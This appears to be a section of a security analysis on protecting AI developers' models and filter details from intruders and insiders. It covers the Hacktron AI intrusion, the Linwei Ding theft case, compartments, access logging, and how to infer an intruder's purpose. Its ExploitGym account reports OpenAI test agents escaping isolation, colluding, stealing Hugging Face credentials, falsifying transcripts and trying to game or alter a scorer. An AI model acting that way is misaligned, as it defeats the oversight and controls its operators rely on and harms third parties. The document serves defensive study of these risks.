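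The researchers asked that employee's Codex to open a pull request, a proposed change that other developers can accept or reject. According to Mint, the change would have added the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" and links to two of the researchers' social media accounts to a documentation file. Nobody at OpenAI accepted it. It was number 1,186,742. GitHub numbers pull requests and reported problems in one sequence per repository, so more than a million had come before it, which gives some idea of how fast the code changes.

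Accounts differ on what the researchers read. Hacktron AI says it demonstrated the access "without actually accessing any internal code". Mint reports that the researchers could read files in the repository. CBS News, in *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, says they retrieved key data about where the source code was stored and managed. OpenAI found "limited reads" of the repository's metadata and of code changes. These statements can mostly be reconciled, because Codex had to read some of the repository to propose a change, and GitHub would have recorded this as reading even if the researchers never saw the contents. That explanation is an inference, so the safest description is that the researchers had working access to the private repository, made limited use of it, and then reported it.

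They didn't reach any weights. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the *Journal* that the repository contains the company's algorithmic secrets, which make its models faster and more efficient, and that it isn't thought to contain weights. It isn't publicly known whether the repository also held feature code, filter settings or test records that would help someone design an adversarial example.

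The access could also have reached other services. Hacktron AI points out that people connect ChatGPT and Codex to email and Slack, a workplace messaging service, as well as to GitHub. An intruder with a different purpose might have spent those two hours searching an engineer's messages for complaints about a filter. The researchers say this was possible in theory, but they didn't try it.

The intrusion needed both flaws, each of which was serious. The first gave control of a forum whose content was mostly public. The second let a token from the forum work on services that held private work. Hacktron AI stresses that this second flaw had nothing to do with Discourse, and that any other service using the same log-in could have been the starting point. OpenAI then narrowed what the forum's tokens could do and cancelled the affected ones. Discourse fixed the image flaw, on the same day according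 to Discourse and by Monday, July 27, according to Hacktron AI.

OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 and said the award was for the flaw on its own side, because its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the hosted forum. Companies have good reason to exclude other firms' servers, since they can't give permission to attack them. But here the exclusion meant that outside testers weren't supposed to examine the forum, from which an intruder could reach employees' accounts.

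### What the Hacktron case changes

The intrusion combined four of RAND's nine categories of attack, using an outside service, unauthorised code, stolen credentials and a mistake in the log-in configuration. RAND regards all but the supply-chain part as ordinary digital security, an area where its experts mostly agreed. None of the methods was specific to AI. The intrusion supports RAND's warning that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't protect a company against the others.

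The intrusion also took little time or money. Hacktron AI estimates that the work on Discourse and OpenAI took the AI agent a few days and people a few hours. Its wider project, which used the same image component to attack several other companies, took three researchers two months and less than $3,000 in model fees. The researchers are skilled professionals and say that human guidance remained important. A group of that size and budget seems closer to OC2 than to the large criminal organisations in OC3.

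The case shows that a small group could reach a private repository at a leading developer, which satisfies the third premise for whatever that repository contained. It doesn't show that such a group could have reached OpenAI's weights. RAND's levels concern the protection of weights, and a company can guard those well while its forum tokens give access to other systems.

RAND's 2024 scores for the feasibility of attacks may now be too low for weaker attackers. RAND expected some scores to change. Writing a reliable program to exploit a memory error used to require rare expertise. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told the *Journal* that until the previous year only a few thousand people were expert at finding such flaws. Hacktron AI's experience with two Claude models offers limited evidence of how quickly this is changing. The newer model succeeded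 within hours at a task on which the older one had failed in several sessions, but the comparison wasn't controlled, because the researchers had learned from the earlier attempts.

According to Mint, the researchers used a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers only to qualified security practitioners. Criminals may be able to get around that restriction, since the security company ThreatDown found illicit access to such accounts on sale for as little as $800. ThreatDown and Hacktron AI both sell security services and benefit when companies worry about these attacks. But OpenAI has confirmed the main facts of the intrusion, which leaves less room for exaggeration than in most vendors' reports.

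Hacktron AI says that, as far as it knows, only Shopify, an online shopping company, detected its wider campaign, although the researchers sent thousands of pictures and repeatedly crashed the programs that processed them. Other companies may have noticed the attacks without telling the researchers. OpenAI learned of the forum intrusion no later than when it received the researchers' report, and the researchers entered the employee's account several hours after sending that report.

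The intrusion came two weeks after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had put a quarter of its production engineers on defence and had found and fixed serious problems. In *The Defender’s Window*, he describes the aim as systems in which several independent controls would have to fail at once to cause a catastrophe. With narrower forum tokens, for example, the researchers would still have controlled the forum but couldn't have used it to enter employees' ChatGPT accounts.

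### Earlier and later intrusions

In early 2023, an intruder entered an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed new technology. Digital Trends (2024), citing a *New York Times* report, says the intruder took details about the design of the company's AI but did not reach the systems that held user data or the code of its GPT models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it had lost no customer or partner data and believed the intruder was an individual with no ties to a foreign government.

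An OpenAI spokesperson told TechRepublic that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" (*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024). Some employees reportedly still feared that foreign states could get in the same way and steal advanced technology. The value of the stolen discussions for attacking a deployed model would depend on whether they described a weakness in a filter or a model, and the published accounts aren't detailed enough to tell.

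The company's test for disclosure is also a poor guide to this kind of risk. It depends on whether customer records were taken, which would matter to customers, and whether a foreign government was involved, which would matter to the FBI. An individual with no government ties could steal a conversation about how a safeguard fails, which contains no customer records, and use it or sell it. An organisation that judges an intrusion only by those two criteria could close the case without checking whether the stolen material would help anyone attack its models.

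Outside code gave attackers another way in during 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Three AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Attacks in 30 Days* describes an attack that reached OpenAI through TanStack, a family of open-source packages for building web applications. It argues that this attack forms a pattern with a series of malicious files on Hugging Face and an unpatched flaw in LeRobot, a toolkit for robotics. All three do involve open-source components that AI developers rely on, but an unpatched flaw is only an opportunity for attack, and web packages aren't closely connected to model training. The TanStack attack confirms that tampered packages can get into a leading AI company, but it doesn't establish that the attackers obtained anything useful for attacking a model.

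The table sets out how far the outsiders got in each case.

| Intrusion | What they reached | Known use in a later attack on a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's employee forum, 2023 | Discussions of AI design | None |
| TanStack packages, 2026 | OpenAI, with no public evidence of access to a model | None |
| Hacktron AI, July 2026 | Employee accounts and a private code repository | None; the researchers reported it and stopped |

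The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. An attacker who used a stolen discussion to write a better jailbreak would have no reason to say so, and the operator would see only a prompt that worked. The cases also became public for reasons that wouldn't apply to a careful adversary. A newspaper learned of the 2023 breach more than a year after it happened, and Hacktron AI announced its own success.

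Intruders have also reportedly reached source code outside AI, at companies that had invested heavily in security. RAND cites a 2010 press report that hackers who had broken into Google could alter source code, and a 2022 report that another group had stolen source code from Microsoft. RAND also notes that most long-running intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A developer could therefore replace a model several times while the same intruder keeps reading its repositories.

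## Insiders with legitimate access

An insider is a person or software agent to whom the organisation has given access. Hacktron AI's researchers needed two security flaws to get into an OpenAI employee's account, but the employee only has to log in. Some insiders read filter settings or work with checkpoints as part of their job, so the third premise holds almost by definition for them. It is less clear how many people can reach files that would help an attacker, and how likely any of those people are to share the files.

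### Kinds of insider

A malicious employee acts on their own plan, such as to found a company, please their next employer or take revenge. Their access depends on their job. A researcher may have the architecture and several checkpoints, and an engineer who runs the product may know its thresholds. A red-team member may have the model, the filter and the list of known failures. RAND puts insiders in OC3 along with large criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. It assumes the insider has much less money and expertise than such a group, but much better access.

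That assumption fails when an outsider recruits or coerces the employee. The outsider then supplies the money, tools and instructions. An intelligence agency that blackmails an engineer is running an OC4 or OC5 operation, and the engineer may have a clean record and no grievance. A company that has prepared for disgruntled employees may therefore not be prepared for this.

Careless employees expose information without meaning harm, for example by leaving a password in shared code or working on a train with the screen in view. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI research also takes place in homes, shared offices and conference venues, where physical security is weaker. Someone who can see the screen can read a filter's threshold but can't copy a weight file.

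Contractors usually see less of the model and more of the data. A firm that labels examples for a content filter needs the examples and a guide to which ones are forbidden. The guide would show an attacker where the developer draws the line and which borderline cases the developer has considered.

An AI agent that works for an employee often has most of that employee's permissions. It can read far more files in an hour than a person can, and it takes instructions from whoever controls the account. Hacktron AI's researchers, for example, used an employee's Codex to propose a change to OpenAI's code. An outsider may also be able to hide instructions in a document that the agent reads. Even without an attacker, a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show restricted material to an employee who has no permission to see it, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They also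 warn that somebody could poison a model's training data so that the model gathers or sends out secrets when triggered. They present both as emerging risks that worry security staff at leading AI companies.

### Why a valid login defeats the usual controls

Access controls check who is requesting a file and whether that person is allowed to have it, but not why they want it. Requiring a second login factor, a registered laptop and up-to-date software makes an intruder's work harder, but an employee with a valid login passes these checks without deceiving anyone. Insiders also already know where things are, so they can skip most of the searching that MITRE ATLAS calls Discovery and avoid some of the unusual activity that might reveal an intruder.

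Google had many such controls when one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, began copying its files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google required two-factor log-in, identified each device, logged transfers to outside storage services and monitored certain data leaving the network. It compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges, and it restricted network access for staff travelling to China. It also limited the most sensitive documents to people whose jobs related to them, including Ding.

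### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models they supported. The indictment alleges that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account over almost a year. He first copied their contents into new documents on his work laptop, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in Shanghai, but he did not tell Google about either.

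| Date | Event, according to the indictment |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding begins uploading files to a personal account |
| May 2, 2023 | He makes his last upload to that account |
| December 2, 2023 | While in China, he uploads more files to a second account |
| December 8, 2023 | After Google notices, he tells an investigator he wanted a record of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
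| December 26, 2023 | He resigns |
| December 29, 2023 | Google learns that he has presented himself to investors as head of a company, suspends his access and finds the earlier uploads |
| January 6, 2024 | The FBI searches his home |

Google noticed the second set of uploads within six days, but it found the first set 19 months after those uploads began and nearly eight months after they ended. Google's investigators found the first set when news of an investor conference in Beijing prompted them to search the history of the insider's network activity, which already contained the evidence.

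Ding also did harm in the three weeks after December 8, when he still had network access and Google had his word that no copies remained. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, states that he downloaded the stolen secrets to a personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the statement.

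Counts of what he took differ because prosecutors measured different things at different times. They alleged more than 500 files in the first indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, and more than 1,000 in the second. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages. The secrets concerned Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department does not mention weights, training data or filters in its descriptions of the secrets.

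In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the defendant intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that his lawyer had told the jury he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's finding that the evidence couldn't show beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding, while copying, intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would.

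The trade-secret convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), published on October 20, reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

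The dispute over Ding's intent shows why an insider's behaviour may be hard to read as a warning. Prosecutors had his devices, his messages to investors and an 11-day trial, and the judge still found the evidence too weak to settle whom he meant to benefit when he copied the files. A security team that saw only the uploads would have known much less about why he wanted the files.

### The xAI and ByteDance cases

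In August 2025, the AI company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The complaint is xAI's account and doesn't establish what he took or why.

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern whom it accused of maliciously interfering with the training of one of its own models. It rejected online estimates of much greater damage. The dismissal is established, but the account of the sabotage comes from the company.

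All three cases concern commercial advantage or sabotage. None involves using inside knowledge to design an input that made a deployed model fail.

### Whether the same access would serve an attack on a model

Still, an employee whose job covers both chip designs and a filter's settings could copy either in the same way. Ding's method suited text, which includes thresholds, labelling guides and lists of prompts that defeat the safeguards, but it wouldn't have worked for terabytes of weights.

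Some insiders wouldn't need to copy the model's weights. Red-team members are allowed to use the weights and the company's computers to design attacks on the model. One of them could do so and leave with a single adversarial example, which is little larger than the original image or prompt. Both the access and the computation would look like normal work, so this route leaves less for monitoring to detect than any other route into a development environment.

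The argument is weaker when applied to particular people. Ding's documents about chips would be of little use in finding a picture that a classifier misclassifies, and most employees of a large developer know about some equally narrow part of the work. A rival company will pay for training methods or hire an employee who knows them, but knowledge of what a filter misses interests mainly fraudsters, spammers and hostile states, so it wouldn't help an employee get a better job.

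Anyone who can change a model, whether an insider or an intruder, has less need for a white-box attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes backdoors that stay dormant in normal testing and make the model fail when a chosen trigger appears. Whoever plants a backdoor has created a weakness and doesn't need to search for one. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of such backdoors an unsolved problem, so an adversary with an accomplice on the training team might well prefer planting one to stealing a copy of the model.

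The third premise is therefore more convincing for insiders than for outsiders, at least with thresholds, test records and other small files. The cases don't show whether anyone with that access has wanted to use it to prepare a white-box attack.

### Least privilege and compartments

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its work requires. Compartments apply the same idea to whole bodies of information, so that the team maintaining a filter and the team handling the training data can't open each other's material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartments as their main remedy and make them stricter at each level from the second to the fifth.

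A rough calculation shows what this achieves. Suppose that each person with access to a secret has a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing it on in a given year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/2000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

If only 50 people have access, the chance of a leak is about 2.5 percent. The figures are invented, but the effect of the headcount doesn't depend on them. If the company divides its 1,000 people among 20 compartments of 50, the chance of a leak somewhere is still 39 percent, because each person is as likely to leak as before, but each leak reveals only one compartment. An attacker who needs a filter's weights from one compartment and its threshold from another needs two leaks, and the chance of getting both in the same year is about 0.06 percent.

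The last figure is too optimistic for a determined adversary. Leaks aren't independent if one agency is recruiting in both compartments, and the agency will choose people who seem likely to agree. Ding's case also shows the limit of least privilege. Google had already restricted the documents to a subset of staff, which may have kept him away from other secrets but couldn't protect the ones he worked with.

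AI agents need the same treatment. If an agent has its own account, with fewer permissions than the employee it works for, someone who takes it over can access less, and the company can tell whether the agent or the employee read a file. The agent will be less useful to the employee, because a coding assistant that can't search the whole codebase will miss things.

### Approval, vetting and departures

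A company can require a second person's approval for actions rare enough that the delay is tolerable, such as copying weights out of storage or exporting a whole dataset. The rule doesn't suit ordinary reading, because an engineer may open hundreds of files a day and colleagues would soon approve requests without looking. Two-person approval therefore protects the weights far better than it protects a threshold or a record of failures.

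Two-person approval also depends on the second person being careful as well as honest. According to the indictment, surveillance footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google entrance on three days in December 2023 when Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at work. Someone willing to do that might also approve a download as a favour. Choosing the approver at random from another team makes such favours harder to arrange, but that approver may not understand the request.

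Before granting access, a company vets people for debts, false credentials and undisclosed ties. A check in 2019 could hardly have revealed uploads that began three years later. To catch changes in a person's circumstances, vetting has to continue after hiring, which makes it more expensive and more intrusive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve government-standard vetting for the highest levels of protection, and think that some measures at those levels may be impossible without a government's help.

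Departures are a more predictable danger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add former employees to RAND's earlier list of attack vectors, and their experts thought that even amateurs could exploit this one. A company can close accounts on the day someone resigns, collect the equipment and review what the person copied in the preceding months. Google did all of this with Ding, but it didn't suspend his account or find the earlier uploads until three days after he resigned. A signed promise to delete files is useful in court, but the company still has to check what the person copied. Former employees also remember what they learned, so the company has to change what it can, such as any thresholds they knew.

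### What secrecy costs

Research goes faster when people can read each other's code and hear about each other's failures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that strong protection makes this harder. They say the burden becomes noticeable at the third level of protection, while the fourth and fifth slow development, reduce collaboration and limit where people can work. They expect the conflict to be sharper for know-how than for weights, because protecting an idea means restricting more of people's daily work. They don't measure the lost productivity, so a company can't use their report to work out whether a given compartment is worth that loss.

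Strict compartments hinder testers who try to find a deployed model's weaknesses before an attacker does. These testers need the model, the filter, the threshold and the record of past failures together, which is also the most useful combination for an attacker. If the company strictly separates these items, the weaknesses may stay in the product for longer. A small testing team with broad access and close supervision is probably better than applying the same separation to everyone, though it concentrates the risk in a few people.

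Security measures also burden employees. Many would accept a record of who copied a weight file, but object if their employer read their private messages, tracked their movements or asked about their families abroad. Such measures cover everyone to catch very few people. Tools that identify people who leak trade secrets will also identify people who report safety problems to regulators or journalists, and employees who know this may keep quiet. Scrutiny of foreign ties would fall mostly on staff from a few countries. After the Ding verdict, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", but seven months later the judge found that the evidence didn't prove the intent that statement implied.

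These objections affect security as well as morale. Researchers who resent the restrictions may leave with what they know, or get around the rules by copying sensitive files to less secure places. A company can avoid some of this by monitoring only access to a short list of sensitive files, telling staff what it records, and requiring a stated reason before anyone opens an employee's messages. Automated analysis of staff behaviour raises the same objections, and its value depends on how well it distinguishes theft from ordinary work.

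## Telling reconnaissance from theft, sabotage and ordinary work

An access log lists which account opened which file, when, and how much it copied. A defender who finds an unexplained entry also needs to know what the person wanted, because the likely harm depends on it. The main purposes of intruders and disloyal insiders are reconnaissance, theft and sabotage.

| Purpose | What the person wants | Typical trace | Where the harm appears |
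|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | To learn how the model works or fails | Reads, often of small files | In the deployed product, later |
| Theft for use | A copy of the model or method to run, sell or imitate | Large transfers, whole repositories | Outside the company |
| Tampering | A model that behaves differently | Changed weights, data or code | In the deployed product, once it includes the change |

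Reconnaissance, theft, sabotage and ordinary work leave overlapping traces. An intruder who copies a training set to build a surrogate makes a large transfer, and one who only wants to read may still create an account or alter a setting to keep their access. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) notes that adversaries may also damage or alter a system to provide cover for a breach of confidentiality. Developers leave similar traces every day when they read code, copy checkpoints and change data.

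### The order of an attack in ATLAS

ATLAS divides an attack on an AI system into 16 tactics, each named for what the adversary is trying to do at that point. *Navigating AI Risks with ATLAS*, a guide from Resilient Cyber, describes the chart of tactics as a life cycle that runs from left to right. For a break-in that prepares a later attack, the main steps are:

1. Reconnaissance: gathering information to plan the operation, for example from research papers and company blogs.
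2. Initial Access and AI Model Access: entering the system, and getting some level of access to the model, from use of a product up to full knowledge of its internals.
3. Discovery: exploring the system and network after entry.
4. Collection: gathering files from places such as code and model repositories.
5. AI Attack Staging: preparing the attack on the model, for example by training a surrogate or making adversarial inputs.
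6. Exfiltration: getting data out of the network.

MITRE's first tactic, Reconnaissance, doesn't cover all the information gathering that prepares for a later attack. An intruder who reads a filter's code in the hope of defeating the filter is doing Discovery and Collection under MITRE's definitions, because they are already inside the network.

Exfiltration can also come before AI Attack Staging, because an attacker who designs adversarial examples on their own computer has to get the files out first. MITRE points out that defenders have difficulty countering offline staging. The exfiltration may then be the last step the defender can observe before the attack.

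The step an intruder has reached doesn't reveal their purpose. A thief has to find the weights before copying them, so the first hour of a theft can look like reconnaissance. Under MITRE's definitions of both Collection and Exfiltration, the adversary may want the material for its own value or to stage future operations.

### Inferring purpose from a pattern of access

Investigators have to infer an intruder's purpose because reading a file is the same action whatever the reader plans to do with it. Intruders may not have decided how to use the file, or may intend to sell it to someone whose plans they don't know. Even a full trial didn't settle whom Ding meant to benefit.

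A defender can still say how far a pattern of access should shift their opinion. Let R be reconnaissance, T theft for use, and E the observed pattern. Then

P(R | E) / P(T | E) = [P(R) / P(T)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | T)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, meaning how common reconnaissance is relative to theft among intruders in general. The second is the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more often the pattern would occur under reconnaissance than under theft.

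Suppose an outsider has taken over an employee's account and read a content filter's code, its threshold file and its list of known failures, but no weights. Suppose that for every intruder who wants to defeat the filter, nine want something to use or sell. If 30 percent of those who want to defeat the filter would produce this pattern, and 2 percent of the others would, the likelihood ratio is 15. The odds of reconnaissance rise from 1:9 to 15:9, a probability of about 63 percent. These numbers are invented, and a real security team would have to estimate them from very few cases.

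Leaving without the weights is evidence of reconnaissance only if the intruder could have taken them. If the account had no access to model storage, or the company shut the intruder out after an hour, many thieves would also have left without weights. Raising the 2 percent estimate for thieves to 10 percent reduces the likelihood ratio to 3 and the probability of reconnaissance to 25 percent. Failed attempts to open model storage would suggest that the intruder wanted the weights.

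Another mistake is to count the three files as three independent clues. If each read is five times as likely under reconnaissance, multiplying gives a ratio of 125 and a probability of 93 percent. But if the files sit in one folder, and anyone who opens one opens the others, the ratio is still 5 and the probability is 36 percent.

The same formula can compare reconnaissance with ordinary work when nobody knows whether the account is being misused. An engineer who maintains the filter might read all three files every week, so the pattern would be almost no evidence of reconnaissance. The same reads from an account in the billing department would be much more suspicious, but honest employees so outnumber spies that an innocent explanation may still be more likely, even when the ratio is high.

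### Hard cases

A researcher auditing a filter reads exactly what an attacker would read, perhaps in the same order, and may then design inputs that defeat it. Investigators can't distinguish the two from the access log, but they can check whether someone assigned the audit and whether colleagues expect a report. An insider with bad intentions could volunteer for the audit, however, and this evidence would then make the reconnaissance look like ordinary work.

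A competitor who wants to copy the filter's design would also take its code, and might want the list of failures because it shows which designs to avoid. The threshold has little value to anyone building a different filter, so of the three files in the example, it is the best clue that whoever read them wants to get past the filter. A competitor would be more likely to go on to the training code and experiment results.

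Stolen weights are more ambiguous, because the thief can use them to run the model or to rehearse attacks on it. The other files taken may help show which the thief intends. Someone who only wants forbidden answers will run the model without its filter, so they don't need the filter's weights or the product's configuration. An intruder who copies those along with the main model probably wants to reproduce the deployed product, most likely to test attacks on it. Leaving the filter behind is weaker evidence that the thief only wants to use the model, because they may have overlooked the filter or may plan to attack the model in a product that has none.

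A customer who probes the public service may have the same aims as an intruder, such as finding the filter's limits or collecting answers to train a copy. But they haven't entered the development environment, so their activity appears only in the service's query records. Comiter recommends that operators watch both query records and access logs. The two are more informative together. For example, a series of inputs that score just inside a filter's limit could come from an ordinary user, but that is less likely if someone has recently read the threshold file.

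### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models running as software agents in a test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, apparently in large part to learn how an automated judge worked. ExploitGym measures whether a model can attack software through a known flaw, and the model proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and each other.

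Some tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

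According to OpenAI, the agents obtained credentials and limited internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied private files from another security test. They also gained administrative control over some of Hugging Face's servers. They modified one private repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but the change never became part of a product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, reports no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets the company offers to the public.

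The two companies discovered the intrusion separately, and several days passed before they realised it was the same one.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI reports suspicious network activity. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shuts it down |
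| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 9–13 | Agents carry out the campaign that Hugging Face later reconstructs |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| July 19 | A separate alert leads OpenAI to agents in its own network |
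| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognises two of them as stolen |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. When it reported the intrusion to the police, it could only describe the attacker as an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. His comment is about OpenAI's intent and doesn't explain what the agents were looking for.

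The alert of June 27 shows how people can stop investigating too soon when they have a correct explanation. Staff knew that the activity came from an approved test, which made it look like a by-product of ordinary work, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes this period in its account of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

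### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face had to work from records of actions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the company's account of how it recovered about 17,600 of them. Most came from logs the agents had left on an outside machine, and the company matched them with its own records. They showed in great detail what the agents did but contained little direct evidence of why. The natural interpretation was that the agents wanted the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) described them that way in July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was finding out what it could do.

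Labelling the actions by stage doesn't show whether an intrusion was reconnaissance either. noze's summary of the timeline, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), labels July 10 as reconnaissance and gives 1,135 actions for that day, about 6 percent of the total. It gives the other days labels such as escape, movement through the network and exfiltration, but an intruder whose only purpose is to learn something may need all of these steps.

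Wijk and colleagues had better evidence of the attack's purpose. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The researchers concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scorer worked, and less at stealing answers.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also examine the record of each run, to check that the agent had obtained the flag through the intended flaw. Submitting a generated flag would then get them disqualified. They searched Hugging Face for other runs of the test, which might show how the scorer made its decision. Many were already confident that their own task had no legitimate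 solution, so they had little reason to search for one.

The agents were about equally likely to copy the test files whether they wanted answers or information about the scorer, so the copied files couldn't show which they wanted. The messages about flags could, but only OpenAI had them, not Hugging Face. Most victims of human intruders, like Hugging Face, will have no record of the intruder's reasoning.

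OpenAI interprets the motive differently, reporting that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Both accounts agree that the agents' larger aim was to pass the test without doing the tasks as intended. The hundreds of agents may not all have had the same immediate goal, but METR's explanation better fits the fact that they had the flags.

METR's investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools, which they say were often unreliable. Their data was missing a small part of the activity. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands or results that agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small test. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note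 otherwise.

### How close the case comes to a white-box attack

The agents broke into a computer system to find out how an automated judge reached its decisions, so they could later give it something it would wrongly accept. A fraudster who reads a filter's code to design a message that will pass has the same plan. The agents combined reading with experiments on the judge. Some risked failing their own task to send information about the judge to the others, much as a black-box attacker uses up queries to learn about a filter.

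The system the agents entered could not have given them white-box knowledge, though, because OpenAI ran the scorer and Hugging Face only might have held records of its decisions. Better records would have given them partial, grey-box knowledge at most. They didn't find what they wanted, and during the period METR examined they never found a general way to fool the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on the check they feared, so the scorer would have accepted a flag they had generated themselves.

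Some agents tried to learn how the scorer worked, while others tried to replace the software under attack with an easier version or to alter the records of their own runs. If these latter attempts had succeeded, the agents would not have needed to know the scorer's weak points.

They were noisy, so they are a poor guide to how a patient spy would behave. Thousands of actions over a few days gave Hugging Face many signals to connect, but a spy needs to open a threshold file only once to read it. When Hugging Face noticed the break-in, it had no reason to suspect that the target was a scorer at another company. It replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers, which dealt with its own break-in, but OpenAI needed a warning about the scorer.

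## Monitoring access inside the development environment

The fourth premise is that monitoring can detect intruders. To detect intruders who only read files, a developer needs to record who reads its files as well as who changes them, and be able to distinguish the intruders' reads from everyone else's.

Government guidance recommends logging, but much of it covers other stages or threats. *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, is for organisations that run AI systems someone else developed. According to SecurityWeek's summary, it recommends that they control access strictly and keep robust logs. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), puts logging and monitoring in the stage after deployment. A developer who started logging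 only then would have no record of who read the filter's code while the team was writing it.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued advice on the data used to build and run AI. One aim is to make the data resistant to tampering, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite this advice when they suggest append-only change logs, in which nobody can alter an earlier entry. Such a log can help expose someone who poisons a dataset, but not someone who only reads it.

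NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to cover AI, including training and test data, weights and configuration settings. It has renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. It circulated a discussion draft on predictive AI in January (NIST, 2026) but still describes the guidelines as work to come. For now, RAND's two reports give more detail about monitoring AI development environments.

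### The inventory

A company can log access only to files it knows it has. An inventory lists each dataset, checkpoint, filter and test collection, where the copies are, and which accounts and services can reach them. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the NSA's list of components, which could serve as the inventory's headings: training data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and third-party services. To help defend against white-box attacks, the inventory also needs to include small items such as threshold files and records of known failures.

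At its second security level, RAND asks companies to either prevent untracked copies of the weights or search for them regularly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that companies document which systems and repositories belong to each compartment, and label files by sensitivity so that staff know which ones need closer logging.

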